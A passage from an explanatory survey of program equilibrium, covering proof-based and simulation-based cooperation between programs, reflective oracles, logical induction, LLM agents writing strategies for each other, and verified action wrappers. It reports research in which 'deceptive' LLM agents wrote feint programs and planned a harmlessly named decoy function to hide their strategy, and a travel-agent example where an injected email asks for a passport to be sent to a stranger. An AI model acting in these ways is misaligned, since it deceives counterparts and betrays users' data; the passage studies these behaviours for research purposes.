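An agent could instead settle for a high probability that its successor is safe. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem fails for beliefs that only have to exceed a probability threshold, as explained in the discussion of Payor's lemma. An agent can therefore be 99.9% sure that its successor's conclusions are correct without having to believe every conclusion the successor might reach.

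The drawback is that every handover carries some risk. If each successor has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that 1,000 successors in a row are safe is about 37%.

Showing that such agents preserve their goals also takes more work. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that many of the logical obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics. *Vingean Reflection* adds that one such logic, developed by Christiano, has its own version of the procrastination paradox. In 2016 Soares reported some success at avoiding the standard paradoxes with logical induction. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not prove that probabilistic agents tile. They sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected payoff, using several versions of updateless decision theory.

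### Do designers need such proofs?

People who replace one program with another usually rely on tests, experience and partial proofs. Several of Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted the obstacle would matter for real AI systems. One expected such systems to be heuristic reasoners that use logic only where it helps. Another thought the obstacle would probably not arise for a system that judged its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use.

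Soares agreed with much of this. He thought it unlikely that anyone would prove strong claims about real AI systems, and noted that people manage to trust themselves most of the time. But he argued that if a heuristic approximates a method that fails, the heuristic will probably fail too. Programs like Contrary, which do the opposite of a prediction, cause trouble for predictors that use probabilities as well as those that use proofs.

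Soares and Fallenstein also consider testing insufficient when a successor may find strategies that its designers never imagined. They cite an experiment in which an evolutionary search was meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Instead, the search found a circuit that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. Such a circuit can pass a test in the laboratory but stop working in another room.

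This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't show that a designer needs a proof of the kind Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied. MIRI's *New report* (2015) makes the more modest case that formal proof is the best available model of how one reasoner can assess another without predicting its every move, though it accepts that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. The model isolates the question of what grounds a reasoner can have for trusting an equal or stronger one. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* rejects even this use of the model, arguing that a purely formal system describes poorly how an agent in the world reasons.

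The question also arises without formal logic. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an AI system has much the same reasons as people to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of itself. Salib thinks AI systems able to improve themselves will probably avoid doing so, but allows that some may not recognise the danger and others may first find a way to keep their successors' goals aligned with their own.

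In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes letting programs modify themselves only if each modification comes with a proof. Amin thinks the idea is worth revisiting because of progress in verification and language models, and the xv6 project shows how much easier long proofs have become to produce. If modifications can't change the proof checker or the rule that requires proofs, people can verify both once from outside, as with the simpler operating system. If a modification can change that rule, making proofs easier to produce doesn't help, because the system cannot prove the missing step with a proof of any length.

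## Programs that run or estimate each other instead of proving

Some code is too complicated for anyone to prove useful things about it, but it can be run instead. A program can run its opponent with the program's own source code as input, then copy the opponent's move. Like FairBot, this program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot.

When both players submit it, the two copies run each other without end, as Howard pointed out, so neither ever returns an action.

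### Breaking the loop by chance

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired the program by having it occasionally cooperate without running anything:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent_source):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return C
    else:
        return run(opponent_source, my_source)
```

Here `random()` gives a random number between 0 and 1, so the program cooperates outright with probability ε. Oesterheld calls it ε-grounded FairBot. With ε = 0.01 and Howard's payoffs, it behaves as follows:

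- Against DefectBot, it cooperates 1% of the time. It gets 0.99 on average, and DefectBot gets 1.02.
- Against itself, it always cooperates. Each run has a 1% chance of returning C at once. Sooner or later one run does, and every run above it copies that C.

The chain of nested runs averages (1 − ε)/ε runs, which is 99 here, and reaches 500 about 0.7% of the time.

Two copies form a program equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2. Suppose player 2 switches to a program that defects with probability q. Each defection raises player 2's payoff by 1, for an average gain of q. But player 1's program now defects with probability (1 − ε)q, and each of its defections lowers player 2's payoff by 2, for an average loss of 2(1 − ε)q. Switching therefore doesn't raise player 2's average payoff as long as 2(1 − ε) is at least 1.

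The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and exploiting a cooperator gives 4, which makes the limit 2/3. The players can choose different values of ε, and one of them can choose 0, because the loop ends as long as one program sometimes stops.

ε-grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Each nested run corresponds to a round, and the run that cooperates outright corresponds to the first round. Oesterheld converts strategies for other repeated two-player games in the same way, and proves that the resulting programs inherit properties of the strategies, such as how far an opponent can exploit them.

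This works only for strategies that depend just on the opponent's last move, because the program runs its opponent once. It doesn't work for grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection and so needs the whole history.

### Three players

With three players, a program would naturally run both of its opponents. If the opponents do the same, each run starts 1.98 further runs on average when ε = 0.01. The average number of new runs nearly doubles at each level, from 1.98 to about 3.9 to about 7.8, so runs start faster than they end.

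Let h be the probability that a run ever finishes. It finishes if it cooperates outright, or if both of the runs it starts finish:

h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that h can't exceed the smaller one when ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.01, the program therefore finishes only about 1% of the time.

Sometimes a program needs to run only one of its opponents. Suppose there are three players, each cooperator gives every player 1 point, including itself, and each defector keeps 2 points for itself. A program can cooperate outright with probability ε, and otherwise run one opponent, chosen at random, and copy it. If one player always defects instead, the other two each defect with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), or 98% for ε = 0.01. The defector then gains 1 point from its own defection and loses about 1.96 from theirs. All three players using this program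 is an equilibrium for any ε up to 1/3.

It works because a defection punishes everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 points or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish one of them by taking 3 points from that player and giving them to the other. If player 1's program runs player 2's and finds that it defects, player 2 may have defected first, or may only be punishing player 3 for an earlier defection. Player 1 has to see both players' histories to tell which.

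### Choosing a time step first

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by letting a program control the random numbers of the programs it runs. Each program receives a list of random numbers as part of its input. It counts the numbers before the first one below ε and uses this count as its time step.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and a program's list begins 0.52, 0.83, 0.04. The program is on time step 2, and proceeds as follows:

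1. It runs all the programs, including itself, on the list starting from 0.04. These runs are on time step 0, so they act at once.
2. It runs all the programs on the list starting from 0.83. These runs are on time step 1, so they first do step 1 themselves and then act.
3. It looks at both rounds of actions and chooses its own.

Each run starts only runs on earlier time steps, so the process ends. The program also receives a full history instead of a single move, so it can follow strategies such as grim trigger.

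The number of runs still grows quickly. With three players, a program on time step 10 would make over a million runs, but only 30 of them are different, one for each combination of the three programs and ten possible lists. If the program stores and reuses each result, the average running time is finite and grows only as a polynomial in 1/ε.

### Shared and private random numbers

If all the programs receive the same list, they are all on the same time step and see the same history, so they are in effect simulating one repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation can then sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating, provided that each player gets more than the others could hold them to. This is close to what Tennenholtz achieved by comparing source code, but it doesn't depend on how the programs are written.

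The players must agree on a source of random numbers and on how to use it. They must also punish programs that use private random numbers, since others can't predict what such programs will do. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can always tell whether a program's output depends on its private numbers, so Cooper and colleagues' programs check only whether another program reads them.

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to run the others on its own random numbers. It can estimate how likely an opponent is to defect, but not determine whether the opponent is defecting this time. Two programs may also reach different conclusions about the same opponent.

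Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing, though at most two pirates can do this. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, even a pirate who tried to defect. With a shared list, the pirates can sustain full cooperation, because the other two can limit any defector to 9.

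With private lists, suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, and any one opponent sees the same choice in every run it makes. Each of the other two pirates sees a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does. If a pirate who sees a defection hires a lawyer, both hire one only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66. Either way, pirate 1 does better than by cooperating.

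Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, full cooperation is impossible in the pirates' case for any programs that use each other's code only by running it. They exclude programs that punish opponents by looping forever. Programs that compare source code can sustain full cooperation, so simulation is strictly weaker in this setting.

The limitation disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma with Howard's payoffs is such a game, since an opponent's cooperation always adds 2 to a player's payoff and the player's own defection always adds 1. The game in which player 1 can punish players 2 and 3 is another. In that game, a defector gains 5 but loses 3 to player 1's punishment and 3 more when the other player defects in response. Cooperation is an equilibrium there if ε is below 1/6.

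Programs with different roles sometimes do better than programs that all choose a time step in the same way. In one game, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Money that is sent doubles, and player 2 can keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 2's program returns $4 without running anything, and player 1's program runs it and sends the money if that run returns $4. Player 2 could then switch to a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. Player 2 would receive the money three times out of four and average $2.25, more than the $2 earned by always returning $4.

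If player 1 runs the program twice on separate random numbers and requires both runs to be fair, player 2's average falls to about $1.69, and player 2 gains nothing by cheating. Only one player simulates, so the loop doesn't arise. Exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared random numbers remains an open question.

### Simulation compared with proof

The two approaches work together. Let A be the statement that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the original FairBot, which searches for proofs. Oesterheld shows that both programs cooperate:

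1. If A has a proof, FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, because it either copies FairBot or cooperates outright.
3. So □A → A. By Löb's theorem, A has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

With CIMCIC in place of FairBot, step 2 is already the "if" statement that CIMCIC needs to prove, so Löb's theorem isn't needed.

ε-grounded FairBot fails PrudentBot's DefectBot check because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld relaxes the check to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.99 in our example. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with it 1% of the time.

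FairBot is unexploitable, while ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable. Lowering ε reduces the loss from exploitation but makes the chain of runs longer. With ε = 0.001, the chain averages 999 runs.

Both programs cooperate with CooperateBot. In Filan's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives a reason why this may be less of a flaw than it looks. A player could choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot, and each later program tests how opponents treat the one before it. Anyone who exploits this player's CooperateBot loses the cooperation of the next program in the series. Oesterheld would still exploit CooperateBots in a real tournament, where he guesses that perhaps 30% of entries do nothing useful.

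To exploit CooperateBot safely, a program needs to find out whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. This is hard to simulate, because the opponent reads source code, and it is unclear what source code "the same program, except that it defects" would have. If programs could run each other but not read each other's code, a program could replace its own answers with D and see what the opponent did.

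Simulation works better than proof when an opponent's cooperation is hard to prove. For example, CupodTrollBot cooperates with DUPOC, but DUPOC may be unable to prove this within its budget. ε-grounded FairBot would run CupodTrollBot and cooperate with it, although it would have to wait for CupodTrollBot's proof search to finish.

Researchers disagree about whether simulation or proof takes less computation. Oesterheld has argued that simulation takes less than a blind search for proofs. Critch and colleagues reply that proof can take less if the programs start with the known proof that DUPOC cooperates with itself. Filan adds that this proof takes a fixed amount of computation, while simulation takes more as ε shrinks, and most of the simulation runs only call the next one.

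Oesterheld agreed that this is wasteful, but suggested that simulation can take shortcuts too. A good compiler could detect that two ε-grounded FairBots are playing, determine that the chain always ends in C and that every run copies that result, and return C without running anything. Filan pointed out that such a compiler would be checking a kind of proof.

Both shortcuts depend on recognising the opponent. Simulating an unfamiliar opponent takes about as long as the opponent takes to run, or many times longer if the opponent simulates back. A proof search may take far longer and find nothing. But for the summing program with a large input, the short proof is faster than any simulation.

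### Reflective oracles

A program could also ask how likely its opponent is to cooperate, without running it or proving anything. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, study an imaginary device that answers such questions, even about programs that consult the same device. The programs return 0 or 1, always halt and can flip coins. Given a program M and a number p, a reflective oracle answers as follows:

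- If M returns 1 with probability above p, it answers yes.
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

The random answers let the oracle handle programs that do the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and at that probability the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle gives consistent answers about all such programs at once.

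An agent can choose between two actions with a single question. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let u(1) and u(0) be the average payoffs of the two actions. The agent asks about a program that works out what each action would earn and returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2

This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks whether it is above 1/2 and takes action 1 if the answer is yes.

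When several such agents play a game, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, for example, each agent chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. The agents don't need a special theory of opponents, because each treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment.

But the agents don't cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they use causal decision theory, which holds the opponent's action fixed. With Howard's payoffs divided by 3, defecting always earns 1/3 more than cooperating. If action 1 is defection, the probability the oracle is asked about is 2/3, so the oracle returns yes and both agents defect.

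A different rule does achieve cooperation. Suppose a program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent, which it learns from the oracle. If two copies cooperate with probabilities x and y, then

x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)x

The only solution is x = y = 1, so both programs cooperate, and there is no chain of nested runs. If ε is 0, the equations require only that x = y, and the oracle determines whether the programs cooperate.

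In games with several equilibria, the oracle likewise determines which one the agents reach. In the earlier game where each player has a different favourite option, some oracles lead both agents to choose A and others lead both to choose B. The agents avoid the earlier failure, in which each modal agent chose its own favourite and got nothing, but only because they consult the same oracle. The theory doesn't explain how agents built by different people would come to share an oracle.

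No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, but programs can approximate some reflective oracles. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses oracles for which a computer can produce guesses that converge on the right answers, although one never knows how close the current guess is.

Wyeth and colleagues use these oracles to solve an old problem about learning. Players who update their beliefs by the rules of probability can learn to predict each other if each initially gives some probability to the strategy the other uses. This is hard to arrange, because a player's best strategy against a given set of strategies may lie outside that set. They construct a set that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the set.

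In a known game that repeats forever, such players come close to a Nash equilibrium: none could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. Players who don't know the game can also come close to one by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random, favoring more probable ones, and acting on it. These results concern long interactions, but programs in a program game meet only once.

### Logical induction

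Logical induction needs no imaginary device. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a stock market for logical statements. One share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The market sets a price for every statement and revises it every day. These prices serve as probabilities, so a price of 50 cents for "this program returns C" means a probability of 50%.

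The market is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

*Logical Induction* (2016) gives an algorithm that meets this condition. For any single trader, one can find prices at which it buys and sells nothing. The algorithm combines many traders into one, adding more each day, and sets such prices for the combined trader.

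The summing program shows how the prices can be accurate before the computation finishes. Let the claim on day n be that the program returns C on input 4ⁿ. All these claims are true, because the total is even whenever the input is a multiple of 4. But the program needs four times as many rounds each day, so nobody can keep up by running it.

Suppose the price of the day's claim were below 99 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait until someone proved the claim, collect the dollar, and buy another. This trader would make unlimited profits at limited risk, which a logical inductor doesn't allow. So the price must eventually stay at or above 99 cents on the day each claim comes up, long before anyone has run the program on that input.

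Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors learn patterns from experience and come to trust their own reasoning. According to the forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, MIRI's move from proofs to logical inductors and reflective oracles partly overcame the obstacle to self-trust but lost the cooperation that Löb's theorem had made possible.

Cooperation can be lost when a version of FairBot relies on a logical inductor. Suppose it cooperates if the inductor gives the opponent's cooperation a probability above 0.9. Two copies that both start from a probability of 0.95 will cooperate, while two that start from 0.05 will defect, and in each case their estimates were justified. The rule about traders doesn't favour either outcome. Payor's lemma might provide a substitute for Löb's theorem here, but its probabilistic version is still incomplete.

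The guarantees also apply only in the long run. They don't specify when the price of a particular claim will become accurate, so an agent that meets an opponent only once may act on a poor estimate. The known algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

Choosing between actions brings back the problem of spurious proofs. If an agent takes the $5 note, a share in "if the agent takes the $10 note, it gets nothing" pays $1, because an if-statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent could use conditional probabilities instead, but if it almost never takes the $10 note, traders have almost no chance to profit by correcting a bad estimate of its value.

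## Programs written by language models that read one another

People designed the programs in the previous cases. Language models can now write such programs, and can read an opponent's source code without a formal proof system. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how well they do both.

### Predicting a program from its text

The first test used 239 existing programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted 88% of the programs correctly after the researchers removed the comments and class names. When they replaced almost every name in the code with a random string, its accuracy fell only to 84%, so it was mostly following the logic of the code.

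The model made these predictions without proving them. At 88% accuracy, it was wrong about 29 of the programs, and its answers don't show which ones. FairBot relies on proofs, so it can miss a true claim but never accepts a false one if its proof system is sound.

For the 154 programs that make no random choices, running each program for ten rounds gives the exact answer. The researchers found the right answers this way.

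### Models that write programs for each other

In the main experiment, two agents wrote Python programs to play against each other. Both used Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each match lasted ten rounds. After a match, each agent received its opponent's latest program and the full history of results, then wrote a new program for the next match. Each series had ten matches, and each pairing played ten series.

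Each program also received the opponent's current source code as input, so it could respond to code its author had not yet seen.

The agents played two games. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the other player earns 0. The other game was the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid that always contains one red coin and one blue coin. A player earns 1 point for taking either coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

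Each agent had one of three objectives:

- Payoff-maximising agents tried to get the highest score they could.
- Cooperative agents also tried to get a high score, but without deceiving or harming the opponent. They could defend themselves against exploitation.
- Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever it helped their score, including through the way they wrote their code.

All three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents. The deceptive agents exploited them somewhat but did not substantially outscore their opponents overall.

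Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs' strategies. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often, and only they often used feints, which are programs written mainly to mislead. Payoff-maximising agents mixed defence and exploitation.

In one Coin Game series, a deceptive agent worked out that its opponent's last program followed a simple greedy rule. It planned to predict the opponent's next move from this rule and choose the best reply. To hide this, it would add a decoy function with a harmless name and describe the real calculation as a slightly improved greedy rule.

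The program the agent then wrote left out the decoy but kept the prediction. It contained a copy of the opponent's old rule and never used the current source code it received as input, so it would have kept predicting from the old rule even if the opponent had changed it. The code also seems to pass the two coins to the rule in the wrong order, so it predicts that the opponent will usually go for the blue coin, whereas the agent had written red in its plan. The program could act on its prediction without a proof that the prediction was correct.

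### How the programs used the source code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how each program used the text of its opponent's code. Programs used this text most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still responded to each other, since GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later strategies as independent of the opponent's previous program. In these later rounds, the language model read the opponent's code between matches, and the program it wrote relied on the history of play.

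In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and most agents settled on variants of tit for tat. These programs resemble those in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), where models write strategies that receive the history of a game but never see the opponent's code. A game with a single round would have no history to rely on.

In a separate test, another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. The instructions suggested searching the opponent's code for keywords, for instance by counting how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appeared. Across ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

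This is less brittle than CliqueBot, because two programs with different text can cooperate. It is also easy to exploit, because a program that always defects could include the word "COOPERATE" a hundred times in code that never runs. The test did not include opponents of this kind, since both programs in each match came from the same model with the same instructions.

None of these programs proved what a program would output. They matched text, copied rules or reacted to earlier moves, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner state that they did no formal verification. AI models have since written proofs about much larger programs, as described in an earlier case, so a model could now try to submit a program with a proof of what the program does.

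The researchers also simulated a population of the three types. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on the starting mixture. The paper calls these outcomes approximate program equilibria. They are weaker than the equilibria in earlier cases because the simulation compares only three sets of instructions, not all possible programs.

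It is also unclear how much access to source code helped, because the agents always had it. *RevengeBench* (2026) allows a more direct comparison by varying that access. A model plays five rounds of 30 simulated games against a fixed program and can revise its own code after each round. It receives either no information about the opponent's code, a reconstruction based on the opponent's behaviour, or the real source. Comparing its results with no information to its results with the real source would show how much the source code helps.

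### The 2013 tournament

Human programmers had tried something similar on the forum LessWrong in 2013. Each of the 21 entries was a program in Scheme, a version of Lisp, that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Every program played every other program once.

According to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, the top three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes this as evidence that attempts to analyse the opponent had failed. But with one game per pair, luck mattered a great deal. Three of the entries did nothing except cooperate, and they scored 24, 28 and 26. A reader ran the tournament another 100 times and got a different ranking:

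| Program's author | What the program did | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots, and otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Imitated opponents that passed a test, but in practice always defected | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
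| rpglover64 | Defected at random half the time | 38 | 32.03 |

Quinn's program did well in the reruns partly by interfering with opponents that tried to run it, so the reruns don't show that careful analysis wins either. An opponent that ran Quinn's program twice used up its own ten seconds and got nothing, while Quinn's program still got a point. Selbram had expected more programs that imitate their opponents, and so more mutual cooperation.

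The last-placed entry searched its opponent's code for keywords to decide whether to cooperate. A reader found that it cooperated with selbram's program because the code contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with DefectBot, because that code didn't contain "quine", "eval" or "thread". The keyword searches suggested to DeepSeek-V3 twelve years later have the same weakness.

The next tournament was held in 2014. Its organiser, tetronian2, let programs run each other but not read each other's source code. This made simulation easier but ruled out proofs about the opponent's code.

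### Strategies written in English

In Glass, each player submits a strategy in plain English instead of code, and a language model reads both strategies and decides what each player does. In each round, one player has 60 units and can either share them equally or take them all.

One of the nine strategies, Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When two Mirrors meet, they could both share or both take, and either outcome would be consistent with Mirror's text. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, but here Claude Opus 4.6, the model that applied the strategies, simply chose to share.

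Mirror had the highest total score, and the strategy that always takes had the lowest. Cooperation coalition came second. Like PrudentBot, it takes from players that cooperate unconditionally. Chivalry came third. It treats each player the way that player would treat someone who always shares. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both punish selfish players, but they also take from each other, because Cooperation coalition exploits unconditional cooperators and Chivalry punishes players that do so.

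The scoring makes cooperation unusually attractive. A player's score grows with the logarithm of what they receive, so a player who shares loses about 0.68 points and the other player gains about 3.43. With Howard's payoffs, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2.

Two other models applied the same strategies, and one agreed with Claude on 79 of the 81 decisions and the other on 78. But as with the predictions about code, there is no proof that a particular reading is right.

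Glass argues that formal verification is hopeless in practice when an opponent writes its program to resist analysis. Like the deliberately obscure code in an earlier case, such a program does little harm to FairBot, which defects against programs it can't analyse.

### When the agent is a neural network

So far, the language models have written short programs that play the game for them. If a language model chose the actions itself, the program to analyse would be a neural network with billions of parameters.

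Proving what a network does on one fixed input is simple in principle, because a record of the run is a proof, as for any other program. If the network chooses its words at random, the claim has to be about probabilities. But an agent that reads emails and web pages will meet inputs that nobody can list in advance, so relying on it requires a proof that covers many inputs at once.

Bound propagation is a common way to prove such claims. It resembles the abstract interpretation described earlier, but tracks the range of each number in the network. Suppose a tiny network receives a number x between 0 and 1, calculates

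h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, 1 − x), score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.4

and cooperates if the score is above 0. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the score lies between −0.4 and 1.6. This doesn't settle what the network does.

One remedy is to split the range of x at 0.5. If x is at most 0.5, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.5 and h₂ between 0.5 and 1, so the score is at least 0.1. If x is at least 0.5, the ranges of h₁ and h₂ swap, and the score is again at least 0.1. Together, the two cases prove that the network cooperates for every x between 0 and 1.

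Better tools track how the numbers depend on each other. In this range h₁ is x and h₂ is 1 − x, so they always add up to 1, and the tool can show that the score is exactly 0.6 without splitting the range. If a max could switch between its two cases within the range, the tool bounds it from above and below with straight lines. These bounds become looser from layer to layer, and splitting soon requires a lot of computation, since halving the ranges of 100 inputs gives 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

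Tools of this kind have verified image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually against very small changes to an image. Language models are far larger, and the properties one wants to prove about them are harder to state. For an image classifier, the property can be as precise as "the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1%". To prove that an agent cooperates with every trustworthy opponent, someone must first define trustworthy opponents in terms of the text the network receives.

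Another approach uses an explanation of how the network works to shorten the proof. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this in 2024 on very small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the simplest proof runs the network on all of them.

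Suppose the explanation is that the network gives almost all its attention to the largest number and then copies it. One can then check, for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers, how much attention the smaller could take from the larger. Combining the worst cases gives a guarantee for all inputs. But the worst cases may never occur together, so the guarantee can be much weaker than the network's real performance. The researchers found that shorter proofs tended to give weaker guarantees, and that a more accurate explanation strengthened them.

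A large network also lacks the explicit rule in FairBot's code that lets two FairBots cooperate by Löb's theorem. A network might follow the same rule in every test, but the rule isn't written in its parameters, so someone would have to prove that the network follows it on all relevant inputs. It is much easier to put the rule in a short program between the network and its action.

### Committing through a verified wrapper

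Without such a program, current models rarely cooperate in a single round. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with Howard's payoffs. The newer models defected almost every time, but the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

The researchers then added mechanisms such as a mediator, a published rule that players can allow to act for them. For example, the rule could cooperate for both players if both accept it, and defect for a player who accepts it alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, accepting this rule is never worse than defecting and is better if the other player accepts too. The models themselves proposed the rules and voted on which to use.

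On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without a mechanism and 0.70 with a mediator. They averaged 0.80 with contracts that let players pay each other for particular actions. After a simulated population had adapted, the average was about 1 with either mechanism.

*Lean-Verified Handshake*, a 2026 workshop paper by Ondras, proves a related result in Lean. The agents can be completely opaque. Each commits to cooperate or defect, and all act through a small wrapper that makes the commitments binding.

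The proof covers games like the stag hunt. Two hunters who cooperate catch a stag, worth 4 to each. A hunter who defects catches a hare, worth 3, whatever the other does, and one who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Ondras proves that with the wrapper, committing to cooperate is never worse than committing to defect, and is sometimes better. Mutual cooperation is also the only equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for everyone. The result extends to any number of players.

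A wrapper can remove the risk of hunting the stag alone. Suppose it makes both hunters go after the stag if both commit to it, and otherwise makes both hunt hares. Committing to the stag then earns 4 if the other hunter does the same and 3 otherwise, while committing to the hare always earns 3.

The theorem assumes that every agent acts through the wrapper and that a trusted component reports the commitments truthfully. Ondras defines the second condition in Lean and gives one component that meets it and another that doesn't, but only sketches how real hardware could meet it. The difficult question is therefore now whether anyone can get around the wrapper, rather than what the agents will do.

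### A proof for each action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses a wrapper that checks individual actions. An agent can use any model and plan in any way, but before each action it must supply a proof that the action respects an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock works out the statement to be proved, checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

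In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to go only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so there is no valid proof and the Airlock refuses. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, which is below the minimum. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the Airlock refuses when the agent tries to do so.

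This reverses the roles in FairBot's proof search. The agent that wants permission has to find the proof, and the other side only checks it. The proof is about an action's effects and doesn't depend on how the network chose the action. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's limits hold for every agent, even a malicious one, if the formal descriptions of the tools are accurate.

The contract can still be wrong. In the travel example, a language model rates the hotels, and both parties agree in advance to treat its ratings as true. If misleading photographs lead it to give a bad hotel an 8, the agent can prove that the booking is allowed. The Airlock also can't make the agent do the work. If the agent never books anything, the contract expires and the family gets back the €300 fee that the Airlock was holding.

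### Is this the program that is running?

In the tournaments and experiments above, an organiser ran the programs, so the players knew that the source code they saw was genuine. Without that guarantee, a player could publish FairBot's source code but run DefectBot. A proof that FairBot cooperates would still be valid, but it would not apply to the program the player was running.

Remote attestation is one way to detect this. It uses a processor with a secret signing key that its manufacturer can vouch for:

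1. The person checking the program sends the processor a new random number.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with its key.
4. The person checks the signature, and compares the hash with one calculated from the published program.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report. To compare the hashes, people must be able to compile the published source code into exactly the same machine code. A single changed instruction makes the check fail, which is useful here because the aim is to recognise one particular program.

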